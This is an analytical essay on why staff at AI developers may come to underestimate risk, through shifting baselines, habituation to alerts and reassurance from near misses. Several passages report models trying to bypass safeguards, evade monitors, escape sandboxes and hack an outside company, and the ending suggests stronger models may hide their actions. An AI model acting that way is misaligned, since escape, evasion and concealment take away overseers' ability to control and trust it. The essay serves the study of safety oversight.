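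AI progress produces both gradual and all-or-nothing data. A model's average score on a set of tests usually rises a little with each version. But whether a model can break into a major browser on its own, as Mythos Preview could, is a yes-or-no question. Staff who follow average scores may therefore see smooth improvement where colleagues who test for particular abilities see a sudden jump.

### An equation for a moving baseline

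The psychologist Harry Helson expressed the idea of a moving baseline mathematically. He proposed that people judge an experience by its distance from an "adaptation level", the level that feels neutral, and that this level is the average of all their similar past experiences. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how the theory, which Helson first developed to explain colour vision, spread through psychology and into economics.

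A plain average gives last year's dinner as much influence as last week's. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a widely used later version that gives recent experience more weight. Applied to AI, it is:

B(t+1) = B(t) + a[x(t) − B(t)]

Here *x*(*t*) is the capability of the best model in year *t*, *B*(*t*) is the baseline that feels normal, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the baseline moves. If *a* is 1, people compare each year's model only with last year's, and if *a* is 0, the baseline never moves.

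Let *d*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) be the felt gap, or how far the best model seems to be above normal. If capability grows by *g* every year, then:

d(t+1) = x(t) + g − B(t) − a·d(t) = (1 − a)·d(t) + g

The gap stops changing when *d* = (1 − *a*)*d* + *g*, which gives *d* = *g*/*a*. This result does not depend on *x*, so the felt gap settles at the same size however high capability climbs.

The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many AI tests into one scale, provides a realistic value for *g*. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later. The table uses *a* = 0.5 and starts both capability and the baseline at zero. The last column uses Helson's plain average instead.

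| Year | Capability *x* | Baseline *B* | Felt gap *x* − *B* | Felt gap with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 42 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 28 |
| 4 | 56 | 29.75 | 26.25 | 35 |
| 5 | 70 | 42.875 | 27.125 | 42 |

After five years, capability is 70 points above its starting level, but the best model feels only about 27 points above normal, and that gap will never exceed 28. If people instead took the plain average of all past capability levels as normal, the felt gap would keep growing by 7 points a year. So the felt gap stays limited only if people forget the distant past as well as adapt.

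Under steady growth, the felt gap settles at the yearly growth multiplied by the average age of the experiences in the baseline. When *a* is 0.5, that average age is two years, so the gap settles at 14 × 2 = 28. If staff compared new models with those from about four years ago, it would settle at 56.

The equation also predicts that alarm rises again when progress speeds up and fades when it slows. If growth doubles to 28 points a year after the gap has settled at 28, the gap rises to 42, 49 and 52.5 over the next three years and approaches 56. If growth instead halves to 7 points, the gap shrinks towards 14 even though every new model is still more capable than the last. If progress stops, the gap shrinks towards zero, and the latest model comes to feel ordinary even though it is the most capable ever built.

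This calculation illustrates the argument and is not fitted to data on people. Nobody has measured *a* for AI developers' staff, and index points don't measure fear. Still, we can roughly check the equation against a real acceleration. Epoch AI puts growth at 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", the step-by-step work that newer models do before they answer. With *a* at 0.5, the switch from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024 would have raised the felt gap from 12 to 20 within a year and to 24 within two. Most of that increase would have come well before the alarm among staff in autumn 2026, so the equation with these numbers cannot fully explain the alarm.

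The result also depends on whether people adapt with time or with each model they meet. Suppose the baseline moves halfway towards the latest model at every encounter. For someone who meets one new model a year, the felt gap levels off at 28 points. For an insider who meets twelve versions a year, each about 1.2 points better than the last, it levels off at about 2.3, so the insider would hardly notice the same overall progress. If adaptation depends only on time, insiders have no special disadvantage. Experiments could settle this by showing people the same total improvement in few or many steps over the same period.

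### Memories and expectations

Frederick and Loewenstein give several reasons to doubt that a weighted average captures how people set their baselines. One is that a single memorable experience can count for far more than its age would suggest. They cite the psychologist Allen Parducci's account of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution and apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing what they had with what they had once owned. An AI researcher may likewise compare every later model with the first one that frightened them.

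Expectations can move a baseline too. In an experiment Frederick and Loewenstein describe, rats received slowly increasing doses of heroin until they could survive amounts that would have killed them at the start. But the same dose was often fatal when they received it at an unexpected time or in a new place, because their bodies had learned to prepare for the drug in the usual setting.

Staff at AI developers also prepare for what they expect, since they study past trends to plan the next model. If their baseline is a forecast rather than a memory, only a model that beats the forecast will seem remarkable, however steep the trend. Under the equation, by contrast, fast progress keeps the felt gap large even when everyone expected it. Surveys could distinguish the two by asking staff to predict a model's abilities before they use it, then checking whether their alarm follows the size of the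 improvement or the size of their forecasting error.

Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shifting baseline from desensitisation, in which people respond less to everything. Their example is a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he has adapted, he is less miserable but cares much more about the extra two feet. If he had become desensitised instead, he would not care about either cell.

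Staff whose baseline has shifted should therefore still notice differences between one model and the next, but lose track of how much has changed overall. They would argue about whether a new version is slightly more deceptive than the last and still be shocked by a big jump, as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly were by recent breakthroughs. That shock is evidence against general desensitisation, but their baseline could still have moved a long way before the jump.

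### Companies with many recent hires

Generational amnesia can lower a company's average felt gap even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose each employee's baseline stays fixed at the best model on the day they joined. If models improve by 14 points a year, an employee's felt gap is 14 points for each year of service. If the average employee joined two years ago, the company's average gap is 28 points. If rapid hiring cuts average service to one year, the average gap falls to 14 points, even though no individual's gap has shrunk.

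This is closer to selection than to erosion. Personal amnesia fits erosion better, if it makes the same employee see less danger than before. The distinction affects what a company could do. The company could teach new staff what earlier models were like, but veterans who believe they remember might see no need for the lesson.

New employees arrive with a baseline, since most have used public models for years. Someone who first took AI seriously with GPT-4 in March 2023 started from an index score of 126, while someone who did so with GPT-5 in August 2025 started from 150. When Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, it was 36 points above the first person's baseline but only 12 above the second's.

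Recent hires may also notice things that veterans miss. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of the public one, a new employee sees about 7 points of progress all at once on their first day, while colleagues saw it gradually over a series of checkpoints. For a short time, newcomers could be the most alarmed people at the company, so a survey comparing new and veteran staff might find the opposite of generational amnesia, even if the newcomers knew less about the past.

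A better test would be to ask everyone what GPT-4 could do at its release and compare their answers with results published at the time. If only newcomers overestimated it, that would suggest generational amnesia. If veterans also credited it with abilities that only later models had, that would suggest personal amnesia.

### Rising capability and rising danger

The public's standards for AI have shifted. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, points out that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. Judges who chatted by text could not reliably tell it from a person, a result that would probably have astonished someone from the 1990s.

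But people can have good reasons for changing the standard they use to judge AI. Chess once seemed to be a test of general intelligence. Then, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could do little else. Its win showed that a machine could excel at chess without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of humanlike intelligence.

The comparison with ecology has a more basic weakness. When a fish population collapses, the loss is itself the harm, so anyone who underestimates the decline also underestimates the damage. But greater AI capability does not necessarily mean greater danger, since a stronger model with better safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. An employee who has forgotten how limited GPT-4 was could still judge the current model's risks correctly from current tests.

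A shifting baseline lowers perceived risk only if people judge danger partly by how big the latest improvement feels. Developers could test this with their own staff. Before employees rate the dangers of a new model, the company could give them all the same information about it, but also show a random half what the best model from three years earlier could do. If the half shown the older model rated the new one as more dangerous, the usual comparison with the previous model would have been lowering employees' perception of risk.

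## Habituation to repeated warnings

Even staff who remember exactly how weak earlier models were could stop reacting to warnings about the current one. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequence. Experiments clearly show that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and obey them less often. The claim that risk perception erodes inside AI developers requires that people come to think the danger is smaller, which these experiments do not show.

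### How to recognise habituation

In 1966 the neuroscientists Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation, which Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009. The response to a stimulus declines with repetition, quickly at first and then more slowly. It recovers, at least partly, after a break. The decline is fairly specific to the repeated stimulus, so a sufficiently different one still gets a strong response. A strong new stimulus can also restore the response to the old one, which researchers call dishabituation. Habituation is usually faster when the stimulus is weak or comes often.

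Habituation differs from fatigue. An exhausted guard reacts slowly to every alarm, while a habituated guard ignores the usual alarm but still reacts to an unfamiliar one. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the place where it developed. An employee who ignores an alert on the usual dashboard might therefore take the same message seriously if it arrived somewhere else.

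Habituation is hard to separate from a reasoned change of belief. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) treats habituation as a way of working out whether a stimulus signals a threat. A *Mimosa* plant closes its leaflets when touched but reopens them during steady rain, because rain is harmless and closed leaflets interfere with photosynthesis. A guard who ignores an alarm after learning that its sensor is faulty is doing something similar.

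A guard who ignores an alarm because he has reasoned that it is unreliable should respond again after hearing that someone has repaired the sensor, but a new coat of paint on the bell should make no difference to him. A guard who has merely habituated to the alarm might respond more to the new paint than to the repair.

### Security warnings on computers and phones

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a version of the paint test in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, 15 people each viewed computer security warnings in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing.

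Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition, and so did eye movements. People's eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Each repetition reduced the number of pauses by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. The researchers also mixed in new images every day to tell habituation from tiredness.

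Their second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time, and had checked that they knew the list. Students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of these listed a risky permission.

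At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. In a statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of obeying by about 2.7% if the design stayed the same, and by about 1.2% if it varied. The odds of obeying were about twice as high after a break of at least a day, as expected with habituation, although the evidence for this was weaker.

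The rejection rate dropped by 32 percentage points among students who saw unchanging warnings and by 11 among those who saw changing ones. Students in both groups who ignored the warnings suffered no harm, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms. That could explain an 11-point drop in each group, but it can't easily explain the 21-point difference between them, because the researchers had assigned students to the groups at random and a warning's colour or movement contains no information about whether an app is safe.

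Two earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues review suggest that repetition can also make people miss a change in a message. In one, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. In the other, more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed such a change by about two-thirds. An AI developer's staff might lose little by ignoring a thousand harmless alerts but a lot by missing a serious one that looked the same.

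### Alarms in intensive care

The students had little at stake beyond course credit and up to $40. Hospital staff respond to alarms as part of their job, and patients can die if they don't. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, intensive-care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and studies have found that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false. Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to "alarm fatigue", in which staff become less responsive because they hear so many alarms.

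Estimates of the false-alarm rate vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. But a valid alarm may need no intervention, as with a brief drop in oxygen. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* classes such alarms as non-actionable. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, under 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable.

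Alarm fatigue may be a deliberate choice rather than fatigue or habituation. If 99.5% of alarms are false, one in 200 is real, and ignoring them is reasonable only if missing a real emergency is less than 200 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. That will rarely be true when a patient might die, but it could be if the nurse would have to leave another patient who is in immediate danger. A slow response therefore doesn't show whether the nurse failed to notice the alarm or noticed it and chose to do something more urgent.

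*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024), a survey, found more alarm fatigue among nurses who reported a higher share of non-actionable alarms. Those who put the share below 30% had an average fatigue score of 27.6, compared with 35.4 for those who put it above 70%. The direction of causation is uncertain, since fatigued nurses may remember more alarms as pointless. Fatigue did not differ significantly with years of experience, which counts against slow habituation over a whole career but is compatible with habituation that happens within weeks and then levels off.

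### When bad cases become more common

Repeated exposure can also change which events people count as bad. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students hundreds of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, students started to call some purple dots blue. People were also more likely to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more likely to reject ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers told students to be consistent and offered $10 to those who did best.

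Only one of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues, with 22 students, tested how people's judgements change when something becomes more common, as AI incidents seem to be doing. For some of the students, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and they stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue earlier. If staff at AI developers react similarly, they might report a model for reading a file it was supposed to leave alone while such behaviour is rare, but regard it as a quirk once worse behaviour is common. They would probably still treat flagrant cases as incidents, because people in the experiments mostly changed their minds about ambiguous ones.

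There is little evidence for this direction outside judgements of colour. In a 2022 study by Sean Devine and colleagues, 419 young women judged pictures of women's bodies. Those who saw the share of thin bodies rise from 50% to 94% became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight, so their idea of thinness had narrowed. The research group Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment with 201 women in 2024 and did not find the effect. It suspects that the test was too insensitive, because participants saw very few of the bodies that people found most ambiguous. Albrecht and Spektor add in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) that the effect seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's, so it may depend on what is being judged.

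Feedback also affects these judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback on their answers, people called more dots blue, as in the original study, but with feedback after every dot, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers did not test a rising share. Still, staff at AI developers rarely find out whether a borderline incident could have led to disaster, so their situation is closer to judging without feedback.

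Concept change and habituation also depend on different quantities. The dot experiments varied the share of dots that were blue, whereas habituation depends on how many warnings a person sees and how often. If a developer runs ten times as many tests and finds ten times as many incidents, the share of tests that produce incidents stays the same, so concepts should not shift. But staff who review the incidents would see ten times as many, and could habituate.

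Albrecht and Spektor describe one influential explanation of concept change, called range–frequency theory. It holds that people judge a case partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by how many cases rank below it. In symbols:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here *J* is how severe an incident seems, *R* is its position in the range from 0 (mildest) to 1 (worst), *F* is the share of incidents that are milder, and *w* is the weight people give to the range. The table uses invented numbers and a *w* of 0.5 for one incident with an actual severity of 4. In the first two rows, incidents range in actual severity from 0 to 10.

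| Situation | *R* | *F* | Apparent severity *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most other incidents are mild | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Serious incidents become common | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| One new incident has a severity of 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The last row suggests that a spectacular incident could make ordinary ones seem milder. Dishabituation predicts the opposite, because a shock should renew people's response to warnings they had started to ignore. Both could happen at once if staff read more alerts after a serious incident but judged each one less severe.

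### How many warnings insiders receive

*Scoop*, a September Axios article (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had tried, sometimes successfully, to bypass safeguards, evade monitors, hijack websites or escape from sandboxes (closed testing environments).

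Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents. For instance, Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs where it could not complete the task any other way.

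Many alerts from tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving would resemble non-actionable alarms in hospitals. When a monitor flags an escape attempt in one of these tests, the alert is correct, but staff may have nothing urgent to do. People habituate to this kind of repeated, inconsequential warning. The same alert during ordinary use could be an emergency, and staff would have to notice the difference.

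However, the total does not show how many warnings each person saw. If there were 20,000 incidents over three months, or about 65 working days, and 100 people shared the reviewing equally, each would see about three a day, fewer than the five daily warnings in the phone experiment. With ten reviewers, each would see about 31. An incident that set off no alert and was found only in a later investigation would not have habituated anyone.

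The figures show that the conditions for habituation may exist at AI developers, but not that staff have habituated. The companies' investigations show that they had not stopped responding altogether. According to Mills, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This came after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The pause could be an example of dishabituation, but it could equally be a sensible reaction to new evidence. OpenAI could tell which by checking whether staff also became quicker to follow up old kinds of alert that the incident revealed nothing new about.

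Habituation explains reactions less well when the same findings recur in successive models' safety reports. Alerts can arrive every day, but system cards usually appear weeks or months apart, which leaves time for the response to recover. If readers are less disturbed by the fifth report of a sandbox escape than by the first, they have probably come to expect it, as a shifting baseline would predict. A later model that tried to escape in 1.4% of runs might even reassure readers who expected a higher rate.

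Habituation could still affect how people read these reports. If every report uses the same headings and standard phrases, readers may skim over an important change, like the people who failed to notice new content in a familiar message. Changing the appearance of security warnings slowed habituation to them, so a developer might reduce this problem by putting anything that has got worse since the last report in a different place or format.

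### From a weaker response to a lower estimate of risk

Habituation to alerts would have to affect an employee in four successive steps to lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The employee would pay less attention to alerts, then act on fewer of them, then consider the flagged behaviour less dangerous, and finally consider catastrophe less likely. The experiments on security warnings support the first two steps but offer little support for the third and none for the fourth.

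After three weeks in the phone experiment, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. Yet by then, those who saw unchanging warnings were installing almost half of the risky apps. The researchers didn't ask about concern at the start, so it may have fallen, but by no more than about one point on average, because the scale stops at 7. The students apparently still disliked the risks they had stopped guarding against, much as Twitter users stayed unhappy about extreme weather after they had stopped remarking on it.

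The brain-scanning experiment could provide a better test. Participants rated each warning's severity on a four-point scale every time it appeared, but Vance and colleagues published only the overall average for security warnings, which was about 3. The individual ratings could show whether a warning seemed less severe by its twentieth appearance, and whether the decline was smaller when its design kept changing.

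It is less certain that habituation to warnings lowers people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Those estimates depend mostly on beliefs about what future models will be able to do and whether anyone can control them, and an employee can close fifty alerts without reading them and still hold those beliefs. Memory could link the two, since people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and they may not remember alerts they barely noticed. But nobody has tested whether people who habituate to small warnings also lower their estimates of catastrophe.

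Habituation could, however, erode risk perception even if nobody lowers their estimate of the risk. An employee used to closing alerts unread would miss any that should have raised their estimate, and might not notice the problem, because people habituate without being aware of it.

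## What a record without disaster teaches

Staff who read every alert and remember every earlier model could still underestimate the danger if they drew the wrong lesson from the absence of a disaster. A clean record justifies some reassurance. But people who learn about a rare harm from experience often give it too little weight, and even someone who reasons carefully from a clean record will underestimate the current risk if it has been rising.

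### Learning the odds from experience

Parents who look up a common childhood vaccine can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Doctors have the same figure, but few have seen such a case. A doctor would have to vaccinate about 9,700 children to have an even chance of seeing one. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain why doctors and parents might disagree about a vaccine.

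They tested the idea on 100 Israeli students, who chose between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, at no cost, to see what it paid. Then they picked one button for a single draw that counted. In four of the six problems, one option was certain and the other was a gamble:

| Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
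|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rarer result of the gamble mattered less. The second row most resembles an AI developer's choice between the certain loss from holding a model back and a small chance of a much larger loss. Sampling doubled the share of students who chose the gamble there.

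The main reason was that the students sampled so little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of missing an event that happens 10% of the time. In the second problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as the odds implied.

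Students also gave more weight to recent draws, as the adaptation equation does to recent models. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so people who rely on recent experience may neglect it even when their record is long.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices and found a smaller effect than earlier work had. On the measure that Hertwig and colleagues had used, the average gap between the two ways of learning was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, and almost disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were again the largest cause. In 36% of cases, people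 stopped before they had seen every possible result. But some of the gap remained when researchers made sure that people's samples matched the true odds.

These results may apply best to a manager who thinks delay is safe. A manager who expects a careless rival to release a similar model anyway is choosing between two risks. A more important difference between the experiments and AI development is that each button kept the same odds however often a student pressed it, while each new model could be more dangerous than the last.

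### Eight clean releases

Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.1% for a company's first release and doubles each time. The risk of the eighth release is then 12.8%. To find the chance that all eight are clean, multiply the chances that each one is:

0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936 × 0.872 ≈ 0.77

A company on this path has a 77% chance of reaching its ninth release without a disaster, but that release has a 25.6% chance of causing one.

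Suppose an employee knows only the record and assumes that every release carries the same unknown risk of disaster, θ. At first she treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* clean releases, she weights each value in proportion to the probability of that record if the value were correct, (1 − θ)ⁿ. Her estimate of the risk is the weighted average of θ, 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after eight clean releases.

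| Release | Actual risk | Her estimate beforehand | Chance that all earlier releases were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 16.7% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 12.5% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 87.8% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 10% | 76.6% |

She went wrong by assuming that the risk was constant, which led her to treat eight different models as eight trials of the same thing. Her arithmetic is correct, and her prior didn't cause the error, since it made her far too worried at the start.

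For the first seven releases she overestimates the danger, and each clean result brings her estimate closer to the actual risk. If she checked her past estimates against the actual risks after the seventh, she would conclude that she had always been too pessimistic. Her estimate falls below the actual risk between the seventh and eighth releases, but she can't tell this from the record.

Someone who considers that the risk may be rising will do better, but they still can't determine from the record whether it is. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the risk stays at 0.1% per release or starts there and doubles with each release. The chance of eight clean releases is 99.2% under the first theory and 76.6% under the second. After seeing all eight, they should still put the chance of doubling at 0.766/(0.766 + 0.992), or about 44%. The expected risk of the ninth release is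 then about 11%, more than a hundred times what it would be if the risk had stayed constant.

If 100 companies followed the doubling path, about 23 would have a disaster during the first eight releases. Of the 77 with clean records, about 20 would have one at the ninth. These numbers are invented, and better safeguards could instead make the actual risk fall with each release, so that the employee's estimate would stay too high. While the risk is still low, a clean record is poor evidence of whether it is rising or falling.

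### How people interpret lucky escapes

A record without disaster usually includes some near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, partly by luck. Near misses can reveal danger before anyone gets hurt, but people often count them as successes.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both differently from the one who failed. NASA staff had particular reason to be wary of treating a near miss as a success, since the agency lost the space shuttle Challenger after earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals.

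In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. To explain this, Robin Dillon later argued in *Close encounters* that a near miss changes how dangerous an event seems by changing what people remember, and has less effect on how likely they think the event is. An AI researcher might therefore give the same probability of catastrophe on a survey every year while worrying about it less and less.

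Experts showed the effect too. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study of the general public and of specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had narrowly escaped a flood bought less flood insurance than people who had not, and some bought none. People who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

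People might take fewer precautions after a near miss because they see less danger or because they become more willing to accept it. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) tested both possibilities with a hurricane scenario. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same whatever they had read about earlier storms. But those who read about a near miss without damage felt more optimistic, and their optimism helped explain why they took fewer precautions. This is closer to a fall in risk perception than to a rise in risk tolerance, although the study measured optimism in general, not just about hurricanes.

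The effect depends heavily on how people interpret a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

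An AI developer could describe most of its near misses as evidence of safety or of danger. If a model breaks out of one layer of a sandbox and the next layer stops it, the developer can truthfully report that its safeguards worked or that one more flaw would have let the model reach the open internet. The experiments suggest that staff who read the first version would take fewer precautions.

Reassurance after a near miss is not always a mistake, however. Let *h* be the chance that a release leads to a dangerous situation, and *c* the chance that such a situation ends in disaster, so that the risk of a release is *h* × *c*. A near miss is evidence that *h* is higher than people thought and that *c* is lower. If someone starts with uniform priors for both and sees *k* near misses in *n* releases without a disaster, the estimates are:

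h = (k + 1)/(n + 2) and c = 1/(k + 2)

After ten releases with no near misses, the estimated risk is 1/12 × 1/2, or 4.2%. With one near miss it is 5.6%, and with five it is 7.1%. Someone this uncertain about both quantities should always raise their risk estimate after a near miss. But people on a hurricane coast already know roughly how often storms threaten them, so a harmless storm is mostly evidence that *c* is lower, and they may reasonably worry a little less. Staff at AI developers are still learning how often their models do dangerous things, so they have less reason to relax after a near miss.

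Evidence from real hurricanes is less worrying than the experiments. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

### GPT-2 and the case for learning by release

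Experience can also correct exaggerated fears. A doctor who has vaccinated thousands of children without trouble is usually right to be calm. People who have only read about a rare event often act as if it were more likely than it is, so an outsider who knows AI catastrophe from books and forecasts may be the one with the distorted view.

The standard example from AI is GPT-2, which now seems harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model and published only a smaller version. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* recounts that the company was concerned people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

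OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it made sense to practice for AGI by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", and OpenAI gives GPT-2 as its example. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and argues that developers can make each one safe by learning from the one before, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

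The argument for gradual release is strong. Laboratory tests cannot cover everything that millions of users will try, and a developer that releases a slightly stronger model each time can fix problems while they are small. If it kept its models secret for years and then released a very powerful one, it would have to get everything right at the first attempt, and nobody else would have had time to prepare. A comment on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as calling it "an advantage for safety" that models have steadily grown more useful. The same gradual growth is supposed to erode insiders' risk perception, and it could well have both effects.

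Releases also produce much more evidence than a count of releases suggests. If a model has had a billion conversations without a disaster, the rule used above puts the risk of a disaster in the next one at about one in a billion. But after *n* clean trials, the same rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will also be clean. When *m* equals *n*, that is about one half, so a billion clean conversations would leave roughly even odds of a disaster in the next billion. The rule assumes a uniform prior, which is much too pessimistic for most purposes, but the calculation shows that a large clean record is less reassuring when future use will be just as large.

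Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting GPT-2's history "in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reports that he considers the model's staged release to have already been an example of iterative deployment. If he is right, the policy worked as intended with GPT-2, and the case does not show that caution was excessive.

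The harmless outcome also doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to delay the full release of GPT-2. If OpenAI had thought there was a 2% chance of serious misuse, it should have expected nothing to happen, and a nine-month delay might still have been justified. GPT-2 may have been a false alarm in that the danger wasn't there, but whether the precaution was a mistake depends on what people could have known in February 2019.

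Iterative deployment also requires more than continuous progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) points out that in AI forecasting "continuous" usually means that progress follows the trend in past data. In the example of the nine releases, risk follows a perfectly regular trend, but the clean record still misleads the employee because she cannot see that trend.

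She could see it if danger produced small harms before large ones. Suppose every 0.1% of disaster risk comes with one minor incident on average. The eight releases would produce about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 incidents. Staff who counted them would notice the doubling long before the ninth release, even though no disaster had happened. OpenAI's argument holds for risks like this. Fraud, bad medical advice and biased answers hurt people one at a time, and weak models cause them too, so developers can learn from early cases and check whether their fixes work.

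The argument from a clean record fails for harms that require a certain level of ability. If making a biological weapon takes ten difficult steps and a model can help with only eight, nobody dies and there may be no incident to count. The record would still be clean when a later model could help with all ten. Years of ordinary use of weaker models could not have shown how much damage Claude Mythos Preview might do by breaking into major browsers, because those models lacked the ability. Anthropic discovered this potential for damage by testing the model before any public release.

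Weak models sometimes try to escape their sandboxes and fail, and developers can learn from these near misses about the risk of losing control of a model. But a stronger model may be better at hiding what it does, so the number of recorded incidents could fall while the danger grows.

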